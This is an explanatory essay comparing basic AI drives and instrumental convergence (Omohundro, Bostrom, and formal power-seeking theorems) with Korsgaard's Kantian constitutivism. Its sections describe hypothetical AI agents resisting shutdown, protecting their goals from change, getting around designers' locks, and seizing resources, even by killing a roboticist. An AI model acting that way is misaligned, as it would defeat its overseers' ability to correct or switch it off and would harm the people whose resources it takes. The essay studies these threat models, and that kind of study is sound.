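# Basic AI drives and the constitutive aims of agency: two accounts of what every agent is like

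## What the two accounts claim about every agent

Basic AI drives and the constitutive aims of agency are two ideas about what all agents have in common, whatever their goals. The first comes from artificial intelligence research. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully unless its designers take care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). On their account, almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to survive, keep that goal and gather resources. The second idea comes from moral philosophy. In *How We Can Be Free* (2024), Christine Korsgaard defends the view that certain principles are part of what it is to act, so anyone who acts is bound by them. She bases this view on Immanuel Kant's ethics and thinks that respect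 for other agents follows from it. Philosophers call such views constitutivism.

The two accounts lead to different guesses about minds that nobody has encountered. The difference matters most for animals or machines that emerge from a long competition, because competition strongly affects which agents survive.

### Goals and drives

An agent is a system that selects its behaviour in order to bring about ends. This definition is deliberately broad, and covers foxes and chess programs as well as people. It is close to the one in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, which describes an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Omohundro's description applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system is built with neural networks or theorem provers. Some Kantians require more of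 an agent. On Korsgaard's picture, as Michael Garnett describes it in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011), instinct simply causes other animals to act, while human beings can step back from their desires and choose which to follow. Her argument about morality concerns agents that can reflect in this way.

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means to something else. Filing a tax return, to use Bostrom's example, is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it, because it averts trouble that would interfere with the things they care about. Bostrom also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and that skill does not determine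 what the ends are. A machine far more intelligent than any human could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some goals are useful as means to a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Omohundro's example is a robot built to play chess. It can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. It will also try to steal resources and to break into other machines to copy itself. Omohundro thinks this behavior comes with being good at pursuing a goal, even though nobody programmed it in, and he compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

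Omohundro calls such behaviour a drive, and defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist, whereas people file taxes without feeling a drive to do so. The "unless" in the definition matters because it allows for exceptions, some of which Omohundro gives himself. For instance, a system will normally protect its goals from change, but it might deliberately add a desire for costly revenge if seeing this change would deter others from attacking.

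### Kant's two imperatives

A hypothetical imperative tells you to do something if you have a certain end. In Korsgaard's example, you ought to exercise if you will to be healthy. People who do not will to be healthy can ignore the advice. All such imperatives rest on a general one, which philosophers also call the instrumental principle: take the means to the ends you will. Korsgaard points out that this principle is not itself conditional, since it holds for every rational being, whatever its ends. Merely wanting an end does not make the principle apply. To will an end is to set yourself to cause it, which already involves setting yourself to take the means. People who would like to be fit but have never set themselves to become fit do not violate the principle.

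The categorical imperative tells us, whatever our goals, to act only on principles that we could will as laws for all rational beings. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone in need of money acted on his principle, lenders would stop believing such promises and the trick would no longer work. A principle also fails the test if we can imagine it as a universal law but could not rationally will to live in a world that ran on it, as Herlinde Pauer-Studer explains in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (2017). Another of Kant's formulations of the imperative forbids treating people merely as means. It is the closest to what respect for others means here, which is treating other agents' ends and freedom as limits on one's own conduct, whether or not this serves one's goals.

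Korsgaard distinguishes the bare requirement of universal law from what she calls the moral law. According to Garnett, the moral law requires principles that all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system. She needs a further argument to establish it, because a reader could accept that every agent acts on some general principle and still doubt that the principle must be one that others can share.

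Korsgaard traces both imperatives to the nature of action. To act is to make yourself the cause of some end. You have to be a cause, which requires means that work, and the cause has to be you rather than some force inside you, which requires a principle you chose yourself. She calls these requirements efficacy and autonomy.

### The house

Korsgaard regards these requirements as constitutive standards, which apply to a thing simply because of the kind of thing it is. Her example is a house, which is for sheltering people from the weather. Anyone who sets out to build a house is thereby trying to make something that gives shelter. If it lets the rain in, it is defective as a house and she has failed as a housebuilder, however good it looks.

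A house can also be bad because it is ugly, like the fluorescent purple one Matthew Silverstein imagines in *Teleology and Normativity* (2016). But the owner can fairly ask why she should care about ugliness, and whoever complains then owes her a reason. If she asks why a house should provide shelter, the only thing left to explain is what a house is. This attracts constitutivists, who hope to find standards for action that leave as little room for the question "why should I?" as the standard of shelter leaves a housebuilder.

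A constitutive standard also differs from an ordinary condition for belonging to a kind, because a thing can fall short of the standard and still belong. *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* illustrates the ordinary condition with gold, which has atomic number 79. If a chemist finds that a sample of metal has atomic number 82, she has learned that it is not gold, rather than that it is defective gold. Chess has rules of both sorts, according to Luca Ferrero's *Constitutivism, Moral*. A player who hands the opponent an easy checkmate has made a bad move in chess, whereas a player who slides a rook along a diagonal has stopped playing chess.

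Four posts without a roof seem less like a bad house than no house at all, and an action that completely failed its constitutive standard might likewise be no action. Korsgaard accepts part of this objection. She holds that a thing must meet its constitutive standard to some extent to be the kind of thing it is, but that many defective houses and actions still count as houses and actions. Silverstein doubts that this appeal to degrees is enough to save her view.

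A constitutive aim is an aim that something must have to count as an agent, and it sets the standard by which that agent's actions succeed or are defective. Karl Schafer, in *Kant* (2019), describes the core of constitutivism more broadly, as the view that the nature of a thing explains the fundamental norms that apply to it. He thinks Kantians do better to start from our nature as creatures with reason, which covers belief as well as action, than from our nature as agents.

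### A tendency and a standard

An agent can lack one of Omohundro's drives altogether, but on Korsgaard's view every agent is subject to the constitutive standard, though many fall short of it. A chess robot that lets its owner switch it off in the middle of a game lacks the drive to protect itself. It is still an agent, because it chooses its moves in order to win, and nothing need be wrong with it. Omohundro would say that somebody had counteracted the drive. A woman who has resolved to get healthy and knows that exercise is the only way, but stays on the sofa, is still an agent too. In her case something has gone wrong, because she has fallen short of a standard that applies to anyone who resolves to do anything.

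Different evidence would therefore count against each claim. If many highly capable chess robots never resisted being unplugged, although nobody had done anything to make them docile, that would be evidence against Omohundro's claim. Widespread lying would not count against Korsgaard's claim in the same way, because she already holds that people can act badly. It also follows that both claims could be true.

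Bostrom deliberately writes of intelligence and avoids "rationality", a word that some philosophers use for something more demanding. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, since such a man could still be a superb planner. He says much the same about morality. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a system might reason flawlessly about means, lack whatever further faculty it takes to grasp those facts, and still be very powerful. Korsgaard would reply that reasoning about means already involves the rest of practical reason. Both accounts concern the instrumental principle, but Omohundro and Bostrom assume that capable agents will mostly follow it, while Korsgaard asks what gives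 it authority over them.

### The probe that computes pi

Suppose a space probe's only final goal is to compute digits of pi. It reaches a planet whose inhabitants, also agents, run their towns on an energy supply that the probe could use for its calculations. They are much weaker than the probe. It can take all the energy, they cannot stop it or retaliate, and nobody else will ever find out. In a variant, the inhabitants are as strong as the probe, and the two sides will meet again.

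Omohundro and Bostrom would expect the probe to take the energy from the weaker inhabitants. More energy means more digits, and Omohundro thinks a system that wants resources for its goal has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting them. The probe need not be hostile. It would keep the inhabitants content if that produced more digits, but Bostrom warns that such an agent turns on others as soon as doing so would serve its goal better. The designers might also have built in some restraint that counteracts the drive. The variant is harder to predict. Bostrom concedes that rivals of similar power complicate an agent's instrumental reasons in ways that we do not fully understand. If the probe seizes the energy now, it may lose more later, and it might do better by trading.

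Korsgaard's view can be used to judge what the probe does, but not to predict it. If the probe is a reflective agent, taking the energy is a defective action, and no less defective when the victims are weak. Respect would rule it out in both versions of the case. A probe that left its equals alone only because it feared reprisals would do what respect requires, but not out of respect.

One can fairly ask whether the probe is that kind of agent, since Kant himself allowed for a similar being. In a footnote that Korsgaard quotes from his book on religion, he imagines "the most rational being of this world" working out how to obtain the greatest sum of the things it is inclined towards, without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. This being closely resembles the probe, although it has inclinations where the probe has only pi. Korsgaard disagrees with Kant because she thinks both imperatives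 are constitutive of action, so an agent cannot be subject to the one about means and exempt from the other.

### From the probe to its descendants

If the probe builds copies of itself, as Bostrom expects space-faring machines to do, and the copies differ a little, some will last longer and leave more copies than others. After many generations, the probe's successors will be selected descendants, meaning later agents, biological or artificial, whose traits result from differences in survival and copying. Every living animal is a selected descendant, and trading programs would be too if firms kept copying the profitable ones with small changes and deleted the rest.

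A claim about how agents ought to act is not enough to predict how their descendants will act under selection. If houses with thin roofs are built twice as fast as sound ones, most houses will soon leak, even though each leaking house is defective by the standard that applies to every house. Similarly, if probes that seize energy leave more copies than probes that hold back, most probes in later generations will seize energy, and Korsgaard can still say that each of them acts badly. To get a forecast from her view, one would have to add that agents notice the standard, that noticing it changes what they do, and that the agents it changes do not leave fewer copies as a result. Korsgaard partly supports the second assumption by holding that awareness of an imperative's authority over us can move us to comply, but this is much weaker than holding that it reliably does. Schafer adds that Kant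 never meant his account to convince every moral sceptic, so it would be odd to treat him as predicting that sceptics will die out.

The account of basic drives starts closer to a prediction, but it also has a gap. Omohundro says that evolution and economic competition both make agents more rational, because rivals look for irrational behaviour and exploit it. But he uses "rational" to mean effective at getting what the agent itself values, while selection depends on how many copies an agent leaves. A probe that used all its energy to compute digits of pi and none to build more probes would serve its final goal very well while it lasted, but it would leave no descendants.

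## The argument that any goal gives reasons to survive and gather resources

Omohundro's 2008 argument begins with a capable machine's ability to change its own software and hardware. He works out how the machine would choose between possible changes, and only then derives its reasons to protect its goal, protect itself and gather resources.

### Self-improvement and rational choice

Suppose a chess robot finds a faster way to search through possible moves. Rewriting its code once would improve every later game. Few other actions help for so long, so Omohundro expects almost any capable system to look for improvements of this kind. But if the rewrite subtly altered the robot's goal, the robot would spend the rest of its existence doing the wrong thing by the standards of its current goal. It therefore has reason to study its own workings before changing them. It also has reason to state its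 goal explicitly, so that later versions, which will rewrite themselves too, keep pursuing that goal.

Omohundro doubts that designers could stop the robot from changing its own code. If they locked it out of the code, it would look for a way around the lock. If they made it averse to changing the code, it could build a second machine to run the better program. These are examples rather than a proof, and they are most convincing for a machine much cleverer than its designers.

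The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the rest of the theory undermines the first drive, self-improvement. He imagines a paperclip-making machine that builds a stronger machine with a copy of its own goal. If that goal counts only the paperclips a machine makes itself, the first machine has created a rival that will beat it in the competition for steel. A machine that could see this danger, but could not yet control its successor's goals, would do better to stay as it is. Omohundro also expects machines to be careful about changing themselves, but he thinks they will eventually go ahead. Salib's argument weakens the case for self-improvement, but it relies on the same concern for protecting the present goal that Omohundro uses in his later steps.

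To choose between possible changes, a system needs a way to compare their results. Economists use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. If each extra win counts as one unit of utility, a rewrite that gives the robot an even chance of ten extra wins or none has an expected utility of five, which is higher than that of a rewrite that guarantees four.

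Omohundro expects machines to act as if they were maximising expected utility, because other ways of choosing waste resources. His example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay ten dollars for each move to a city she prefers, then after three moves she is back where she started, thirty dollars poorer and still willing to pay for the same moves. As Omohundro reads it, a theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann implies that any agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility is open to losses like hers. Competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, but a machine that can inspect its own design could look for all of them.

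Bostrom thinks this gives agents less reason to be consistent than it may seem. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having incoherent beliefs, and fixing them takes effort. That seems right, but the rest of the derivation can still work, because its next steps need an agent that compares possible futures by how well they fulfil its goal, and it can do that without being perfectly consistent.

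### Protecting the goal and the score

Suppose someone offers to change the chess robot's utility function so that it values checkers as well. The robot expects to win a thousand games of chess if it refuses, or six hundred games each of chess and checkers if it agrees. The altered robot would be content with the second outcome. But the robot has to decide using its current function, which counts only chess, so it will refuse. Omohundro thinks nearly all systems will protect their utility functions for this reason.

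In the 2008 talk, Omohundro allows two exceptions besides the desire for costly revenge. A system might have a peculiar goal that refers to its own utility function, such as maximising the time that function equals zero. Or the function might take up so much storage that it is worth deleting a part the system never expects to use. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds cases in which a system changes its goals under pressure. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones to avoid destruction. In these cases the system still judges the change by its present goal, and finds that refusing would be worse.

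The robot also needs to track how well it is doing, perhaps with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to maximise the counter, it can stop playing and simply raise the number. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button all day and refused food. If the robot's goal is to win actual games, a false count would mislead it, so it has reason to keep the counter accurate. Omohundro thinks the outcome depends on exactly how the designers formulate the goal. His claim that systems will protect their measurements therefore applies best to systems whose goals concern the outside world.

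### Staying switched on and gathering resources

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) states the argument for self-protection in a single sentence. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew can explain to friends why a chess robot should try to stay on. The robot has a reason to stay on if it can see that it will play more chess that way, even if it has no fear of death.

In the 2013 version of the argument, this comparison leads the robot to strengthen its body, store its data in several places and learn to detect deception. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has reason to kill him, because nothing in its goal counts against killing. It may also make copies of itself and spread them out, so that no single accident can end the chess playing. Each copy would still try to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the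 others'.

The last drive is to gather resources. Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and energy, and the chess robot could also use money for books and tutors. The robot does better to get these early, since it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. Omohundro infers that such systems will explore, eventually in space, and will get what others own through trade, theft or murder. He also expects them to try to use what they have efficiently, following what he calls a "resource balance principle". If another hour of computing would bring two more wins when spent on openings and five when spent on endgames, the robot should move time from openings to endgames until an extra hour would add as many wins in either.

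The chess robot has only one goal, which makes the argument look stronger than it would for most agents. Omohundro knows this, and he proposes giving machines cooperative goals and constraining them with laws, as human societies constrain sociopaths. His argument gives an agent a reason to take resources, but the agent's other goals can outweigh that reason.

### Bostrom's five values

Omohundro's argument covers almost any goal, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis adds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Bostrom's main reason is that skill at finding plans is useful whatever the plan is for. One might object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly worth doing and be moved to do it. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone without some desire would answer this objection, but Bostrom does not need Hume to be right, because an agent's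 existing desires might be strong enough to override its beliefs about what is worth doing.

Bostrom accepts that the thesis has limits. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which agents are possible, not which are common. He expects that evolved aliens would care about things like food, injury and offspring, and that social aliens might resent free-riders.

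Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Goal-content integrity means keeping one's present final goals from being changed. Cognitive enhancement usually helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions. One exception is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn what an agent has into what it values. The hand-loom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have had good reasons, since the new machines served other people's goals at the expense of theirs.

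Bostrom thinks that goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival. People usually want to survive for its own sake, but a software agent can move to another machine or leave behind an exact duplicate. The probe computing pi might face a choice between being destroyed while an identical probe carries on the calculation, and surviving but from then on wanting only to count grains of sand. By its present goal, the first outcome is almost no loss and the second is a disaster, because its own survival matters only as a way to keep something computing pi. Bostrom suggests that if such agents could also swap memories and skills freely, it might make more sense to tell them apart by their goals than by their bodies or personalities.

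Even so, an agent sometimes has reason to change its final goals. It may want to be a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one, or others may treat it differently depending on its goals. Bostrom's most interesting case concerns trust. An agent may miss out on good deals because its partners suspect that it will break its word when doing so benefits it. It could solve this problem by making promise-keeping one of its final goals and letting its partners check that it had done so. It would then keep its promises for their own sake, even though it adopted that goal for its own advantage. This resembles what Kant asked of the man who borrows money. But the agent has this reason only towards partners who can inspect its goals and have something to offer, and the weaker inhabitants of the probe's planet have nothing to offer that the probe cannot simply take.

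Even an agent with modest goals can have reason to gather many resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as it has no better use for those resources. An agent that cares about only one small region could use materials from elsewhere to defend it. Collecting them might also take little effort, because a single spacecraft able to copy itself could in time settle a large part of the universe. This reasoning applies best to a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals. If an agent starts late, others may already have taken everything within reach, and if its technology is inefficient, expansion may use more resources than it is worth.

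Lists like Bostrom's have a precedent in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described "primary goods", which a rational person wants whatever else she wants. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Rawls needed such a list because he imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own aims in life, much as Bostrom wants to predict what an agent will do without knowing its final goal. But Rawls used his list to ask how a society should share these goods fairly. Their usefulness to everyone does not answer that question, and an agent of the kind Bostrom describes has no reason to consider it.

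Bostrom claims that the five values are useful and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026) disputes this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The mathematical work on the subject mostly concerns whether the values are useful.

### A model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and its resources limit its choices. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the regions' scores, each of which depends on the region's final state. The agent always finds a strategy with the highest possible utility.

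In the probe example, one region holds the probe's computers, where the score depends on digits of pi, and another is the inhabited planet, where the score is the same whatever happens. Let *u* be the highest score the probe can reach outside the planet without using anything from it. Suppose the probe could collect resources from the planet without any lasting loss, and use them to score more than *u* outside it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best strategy then extracts resources from the planet at least once. A strategy that extracts nothing scores at most *u* outside the planet, and the planet adds the same amount either way, so the strategy loses to one that uses the planet's resources.

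Another theorem covers a probe that cares somewhat about the planet. If the difference between the planet's best and worst states is worth 5 to the probe, and the planet's energy would add 8 to its score elsewhere, the probe will still extract resources. If that difference were worth 10, the theorem would not determine what the probe does. A slight concern for others is therefore not enough to protect them when the probe has much to gain.

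Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. The theorems are also weaker than they may sound, since a probe that put one solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy them. They get a harsher result in a toy example, the "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of cells marked 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. As long as those regions start with enough 0s, it burns all but at most one cell in any region it does not care about. In a region it does care about, it turns the cells into 1s or burns them for use elsewhere. Both outcomes are bad for inhabitants who liked the cells as they were.

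The model also implies that an agent will trade only as long as trade brings in more than force would. This casts doubt on the hope, which the AI researcher Mark Waser had defended, that intelligent agents will be ethical because cooperation benefits them.

All this assumes that the agent maximises perfectly, that it can act in each region independently, and that it stands outside the universe it acts on. The last assumption makes self-preservation awkward to study. One can stipulate that the agent loses all its useful actions if a certain region enters a certain state, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves find this ad hoc. The model includes other agents only as parts of a region whose reactions the agent can predict, which seriously limits what it can show about long competition between equals.

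### Counting the open outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) deal with shutdown directly in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. The agent knows which state it is in and always acts optimally. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. The paper's main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so only where they end up matters.

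The claim that most reward functions favour staying on needs a definition of "most", because there are infinitely many reward functions. One solution is to take any one reward function and consider every way of shuffling which states get which rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can end up killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and these outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A fruit gets the 10 in four of the six possible orders, and death gets it in the other two.

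The theorem of Turner and colleagues extends this idea. Suppose we can turn one set of final outcomes into part of a larger set by swapping the labels of some states. Then, given some conditions on how the sets overlap, at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is a single state, and an agent that stays on can usually settle in many others, so the theorem implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

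They define power roughly as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect an average reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3. Seeking power in this sense is not always best. In a small environment they describe, one move leads to more power than another, 3/4 against 2/3, but has only a 1/3 probability of being the best move.

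A simple calculation shows where the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from. Suppose an agent has two options. The first leads only to shutdown, and the second keeps three other outcomes open. We draw the values of all four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each outcome has a probability of 1/4 of being the best. The second option therefore gives access to the best outcome with probability 3/4. With 99 open outcomes the probability is 99/100, and with *n* it is *n*/(*n* + 1). Counting the possible orders of the four values gives the same answer, since 18 of the 24 put one of the three open outcomes first. The definition of "most" in Turner and colleagues' paper guarantees only that at least half of the orders do not favour shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli prove the stronger result that the tendency grows in proportion to the number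 of outcomes.

They also show that the agent need not choose perfectly, as long as someone can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger by changing its settings, such as its reward function. A program that always walks into the ghost does not meet this condition. A learning program that never finds its way out of the first room of a game also fails to meet it, because no reward placed outside that room could affect the program. But a program that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random escapes the ghost two times out of three, so it counts as having the tendency even though it has no goal. The counting argument is therefore more general than Omohundro's, but it has less to do with agency.

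The figure of 99/100 assumes that the values are drawn independently from one distribution. Designers don't choose goals that way, so the calculation doesn't show that a particular agent will resist shutdown with that probability. If designers reliably made an agent value shutdown most whenever someone pressed the off switch, it would let itself be switched off however many other outcomes were available. The probability also depends on how we count outcomes. If we divide shutdown into three outcomes, according to which of three warehouses stores the machine, and give each its own independent value, the probability that the best outcome requires staying on falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

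The calculation also doesn't show how much better the best open outcome is, or whether reaching it would hurt anyone. An agent might stay switched on and spend its time harmlessly. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The goals of selected descendants would not be random draws either, because agents that chose early shutdown would have had less time to leave copies.

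## Korsgaard's argument that acting commits an agent to moral law

Omohundro and Bostrom start with an agent that already has a goal, and ask what would help it. Korsgaard starts further back. She asks what makes a movement somebody's action, rather than something that merely happens in them, and she thinks the answer leads to morality. The fullest statement comes from Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-constitution*, a book that draws on Plato and Aristotle as well as Kant. Its title refers to her idea that people make themselves into agents by the way they choose. The case runs as follows:

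1. To act is to make yourself the cause of some end.
2. Being a cause requires efficacy, so the instrumental principle applies to anyone who acts.
3. The cause has to be you as a whole, which requires autonomy, or choosing on a principle of your own.
4. A principle covers every relevantly similar case, so you have to will it as a universal law.
5. The law has to hold for all rational beings, and the reasons it gives have to be reasons they can share.
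6. Acting therefore commits you to treating other agents' ends and freedom as limits on what you do.

Through the step about universal law, Korsgaard's argument concerns a single agent. Other people become relevant only with the demand that reasons be shareable, which is the weakest step in the argument.

### Acting as a whole

Korsgaard explains what it is to act "as a whole" by comparing a person to a state, as Plato did. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* gives the example of Canada's foreign minister demanding that Iran stop developing nuclear technology. This counts as Canada's demand because the country's constitution gives that office the authority to speak for everyone, whereas a Canadian pundit who demanded the same thing would only be giving his own opinion. Korsgaard thinks a person also has a constitution, under which desire proposes an action and reason decides whether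 to adopt it. If a desire moves someone without reason's consent, part of her has moved but she has not acted. In *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) contrasts this with a picture she finds in Hume, in which reason and passion fight for control. She prefers the constitutional picture because it can explain how an action differs from a mere event.

Korsgaard's main argument for autonomy is the argument against particularistic willing. Kant called the policy behind an action its maxim, which has the form "do this in order to bring about that." To will particularistically is to adopt a maxim for the present occasion only, with no implications for any other. Korsgaard thinks nobody can do this and still be an agent.

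Suppose a woman is torn between going for a walk and staying in. If she has a principle that favours exercise, she can regard the choice as hers, because the principle represents her. Without any principle, she goes for a walk only because that wish is stronger, and she merely watches it happen. Tomorrow a different wish will be strongest. Nothing connects these episodes, so she is only what Korsgaard calls "a mere heap" of impulses, with nobody distinct from them who could cause an action.

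This requirement is weaker than it sounds. Cummiskey (2011) explains in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* that a universal principle can be very specific, and that the agent can revise it when she meets a case she had not thought of. Even a man who always does whatever he feels like, because he feels like it, has a universal principle.

Garnett doubts that agents need even this much. He borrows Harry Frankfurt's example of a mother who has concluded that she ought to give her child up for adoption but cannot sign the papers when the time comes. She acts on her desire to keep this child, and she wants that desire to move her. But she has no view about what other mothers should do, or about what she would do with another child. Garnett compares her to a child who wants his own blanket and would not accept an identical one. Korsgaard could say that the mother has stopped reflecting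 too soon, since she could step back from this desire as well. But, as Garnett points out, people can also step back from their principles and see them as further forces at work in them, and everyone has to stop reflecting at some point.

It is hard to deny that the mother acts, so the example is good evidence that not every action needs a general principle. It is weaker evidence against the idea that someone with no lasting commitments would not be much of an agent. A chess robot or a probe with one permanent goal would meet that condition, since the goal counts as a lasting commitment.

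### Kant's argument and its two imperatives

Korsgaard's paper in the *Belgrade Philosophical Annual*, *How We Can Be Free*, approaches the same conclusion through the third section of Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. Korsgaard finds a five-step argument there:

1. A rational will has to regard itself as free, in the sense that nothing outside it determines what it does.
2. A will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws, so the will must have a law.
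3. This law cannot come from outside, because the will would then not be free. The will must be its own law.
4. If no other law binds the will, the only principles that bind it are those that are laws because of their universal form.
5. The categorical imperative tells us to act on such principles, so it is the law of a rational will.

Korsgaard claims that we have to choose as if we were free, though she accepts that we cannot know that we are. She imagines that a device in your brain will determine all your thoughts today, and that you know this. You decide to work, realise that the device must have caused the decision, and rebelliously go shopping instead. Then you realise that the device must have caused that too. Guessing what the device will do does not help you decide anything, so you still have to choose.

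The step to universal form depends on what Korsgaard calls the Content Argument. If the law against insincere promises rested on a law that we must obey God, it would bind only those whom the law about God binds. Any law that rests on another is limited in this way, so a law for every rational being cannot rest on another law. Kant concludes that only the universal form of such a law can make it a law. Korsgaard notices that "universal" here can describe a principle that everyone may act on or one that everyone must act on, and Kant never explicitly separates the two.

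Kant thought the argument needed something more, because he could not see how a law that does not appeal to our desires could motivate us. He saw no such problem with hypothetical imperatives, since someone who wants to be healthy already has a motive to exercise. Korsgaard thinks this was a mistake, because the reason to exercise comes from willing health as an end rather than from wanting it. If you had a duty to look after your health, you would have that reason whether or not you wanted to be healthy.

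Korsgaard argues that the hypothetical and categorical imperatives both arise from an agent's power as a rational cause. Means are the causes available to an agent, and causes operate according to laws, so willing an end involves both taking the means and having a law. If she is right, it is inconsistent to find the instrumental principle obvious but the categorical imperative mysterious. Her argument seriously challenges the view that an agent is a system for finding means and that morality is optional.

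But Korsgaard acknowledges that the challenge does not by itself establish morality. She says it "remained for Kant to prove" that the principles we should treat as laws for ourselves are the ones we would treat as laws for anyone in our circumstances. If they are the same, acting well includes both effectiveness and morality.

### Self-preservation without a further goal

Omohundro's chess robot stays switched on so that it can play more chess. In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard instead treats survival as part of an animal's function. Chappell (2010) reports in *Book Review. Self-Constitution* that she follows Aristotle in thinking that a giraffe's function is to be a giraffe, which means to go on being one and to produce more of them. For a giraffe, being alive consists in maintaining itself. It eats leaves to keep going, but it doesn't keep going in order to achieve something else. A probe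 that repaired itself only to compute more digits of pi would not be maintaining itself in this sense, even if it took just as much care to stay intact.

People have a similar task, which is to hold themselves together as agents. Chappell says Korsgaard means maintaining a self as much as creating one, so no single action can complete the task, and it lasts as long as the person does.

An agent has to maintain her unity, which is not the same as her life. Korsgaard's just person follows her principles whatever happens to her, presumably even if it kills her. Bostrom's agents can also put their final goal above survival, but they usually have reason to keep that goal exactly as it is. The just person's only fixed commitment is to acting justly, and she will give up a more particular principle if she finds a case where it fails.

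### From universal law to respect

Korsgaard's own example shows why universal law is not enough. Suppose you and I want the same object, and I think I have a reason to shoot you to get it. If I universalise, I have to admit that you have just as good a reason to shoot me. I can admit this and still try to shoot first. Each of us then acts on a principle that we grant to everyone, but neither respects the other. Korsgaard calls these reasons private, because yours have no force for me. Public reasons have force for everyone, so I would have to take yours into account when deciding what to do. She therefore needs to show that reasons are public.

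One of Korsgaard's two main arguments, which she restates in *Valuing Our Humanity* (Korsgaard 2021), concerns the value people place on themselves. Rational agents pursue an end only if they take it to be good. But most of our ends are things we happen to want and are not valuable in themselves. A stamp collector treats stamps as worth collecting because she has chosen to collect them, and she need not believe that they matter apart from that choice. She therefore treats her own choices as a source of value, and in doing so she values what Kant called her humanity, the capacity to set ends by rational choice. Other people have the same capacity, so consistency seems to require her to value it in them too.

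Critics have replied that the source of all value need not itself be valuable. Korsgaard now answers that we normally value a person by treating what matters to her as mattering. The stamp collector treats her own interests this way only because they are hers, which shows that she values herself. Paul Guyer has a more basic objection, which Erkan (2025) sets out in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*. If we must value humanity to be rational agents, someone can ask why we should care about being rational agents. Guyer thinks Korsgaard can stop this questioning only by assuming from the start that something is valuable.

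The probe that computes pi is also a problem for Korsgaard's reply. It may regard the digits as important without thinking that its wanting them makes them so, and it may regard itself as a piece of equipment. That would explain why it would let itself be destroyed if an identical probe took over. Even if the stamp collector values her own humanity, she might not value anyone else's. Alan Gewirth starts from what agents need rather than what they value, but he also has to show why an agent's concern for herself commits her to concern for others.

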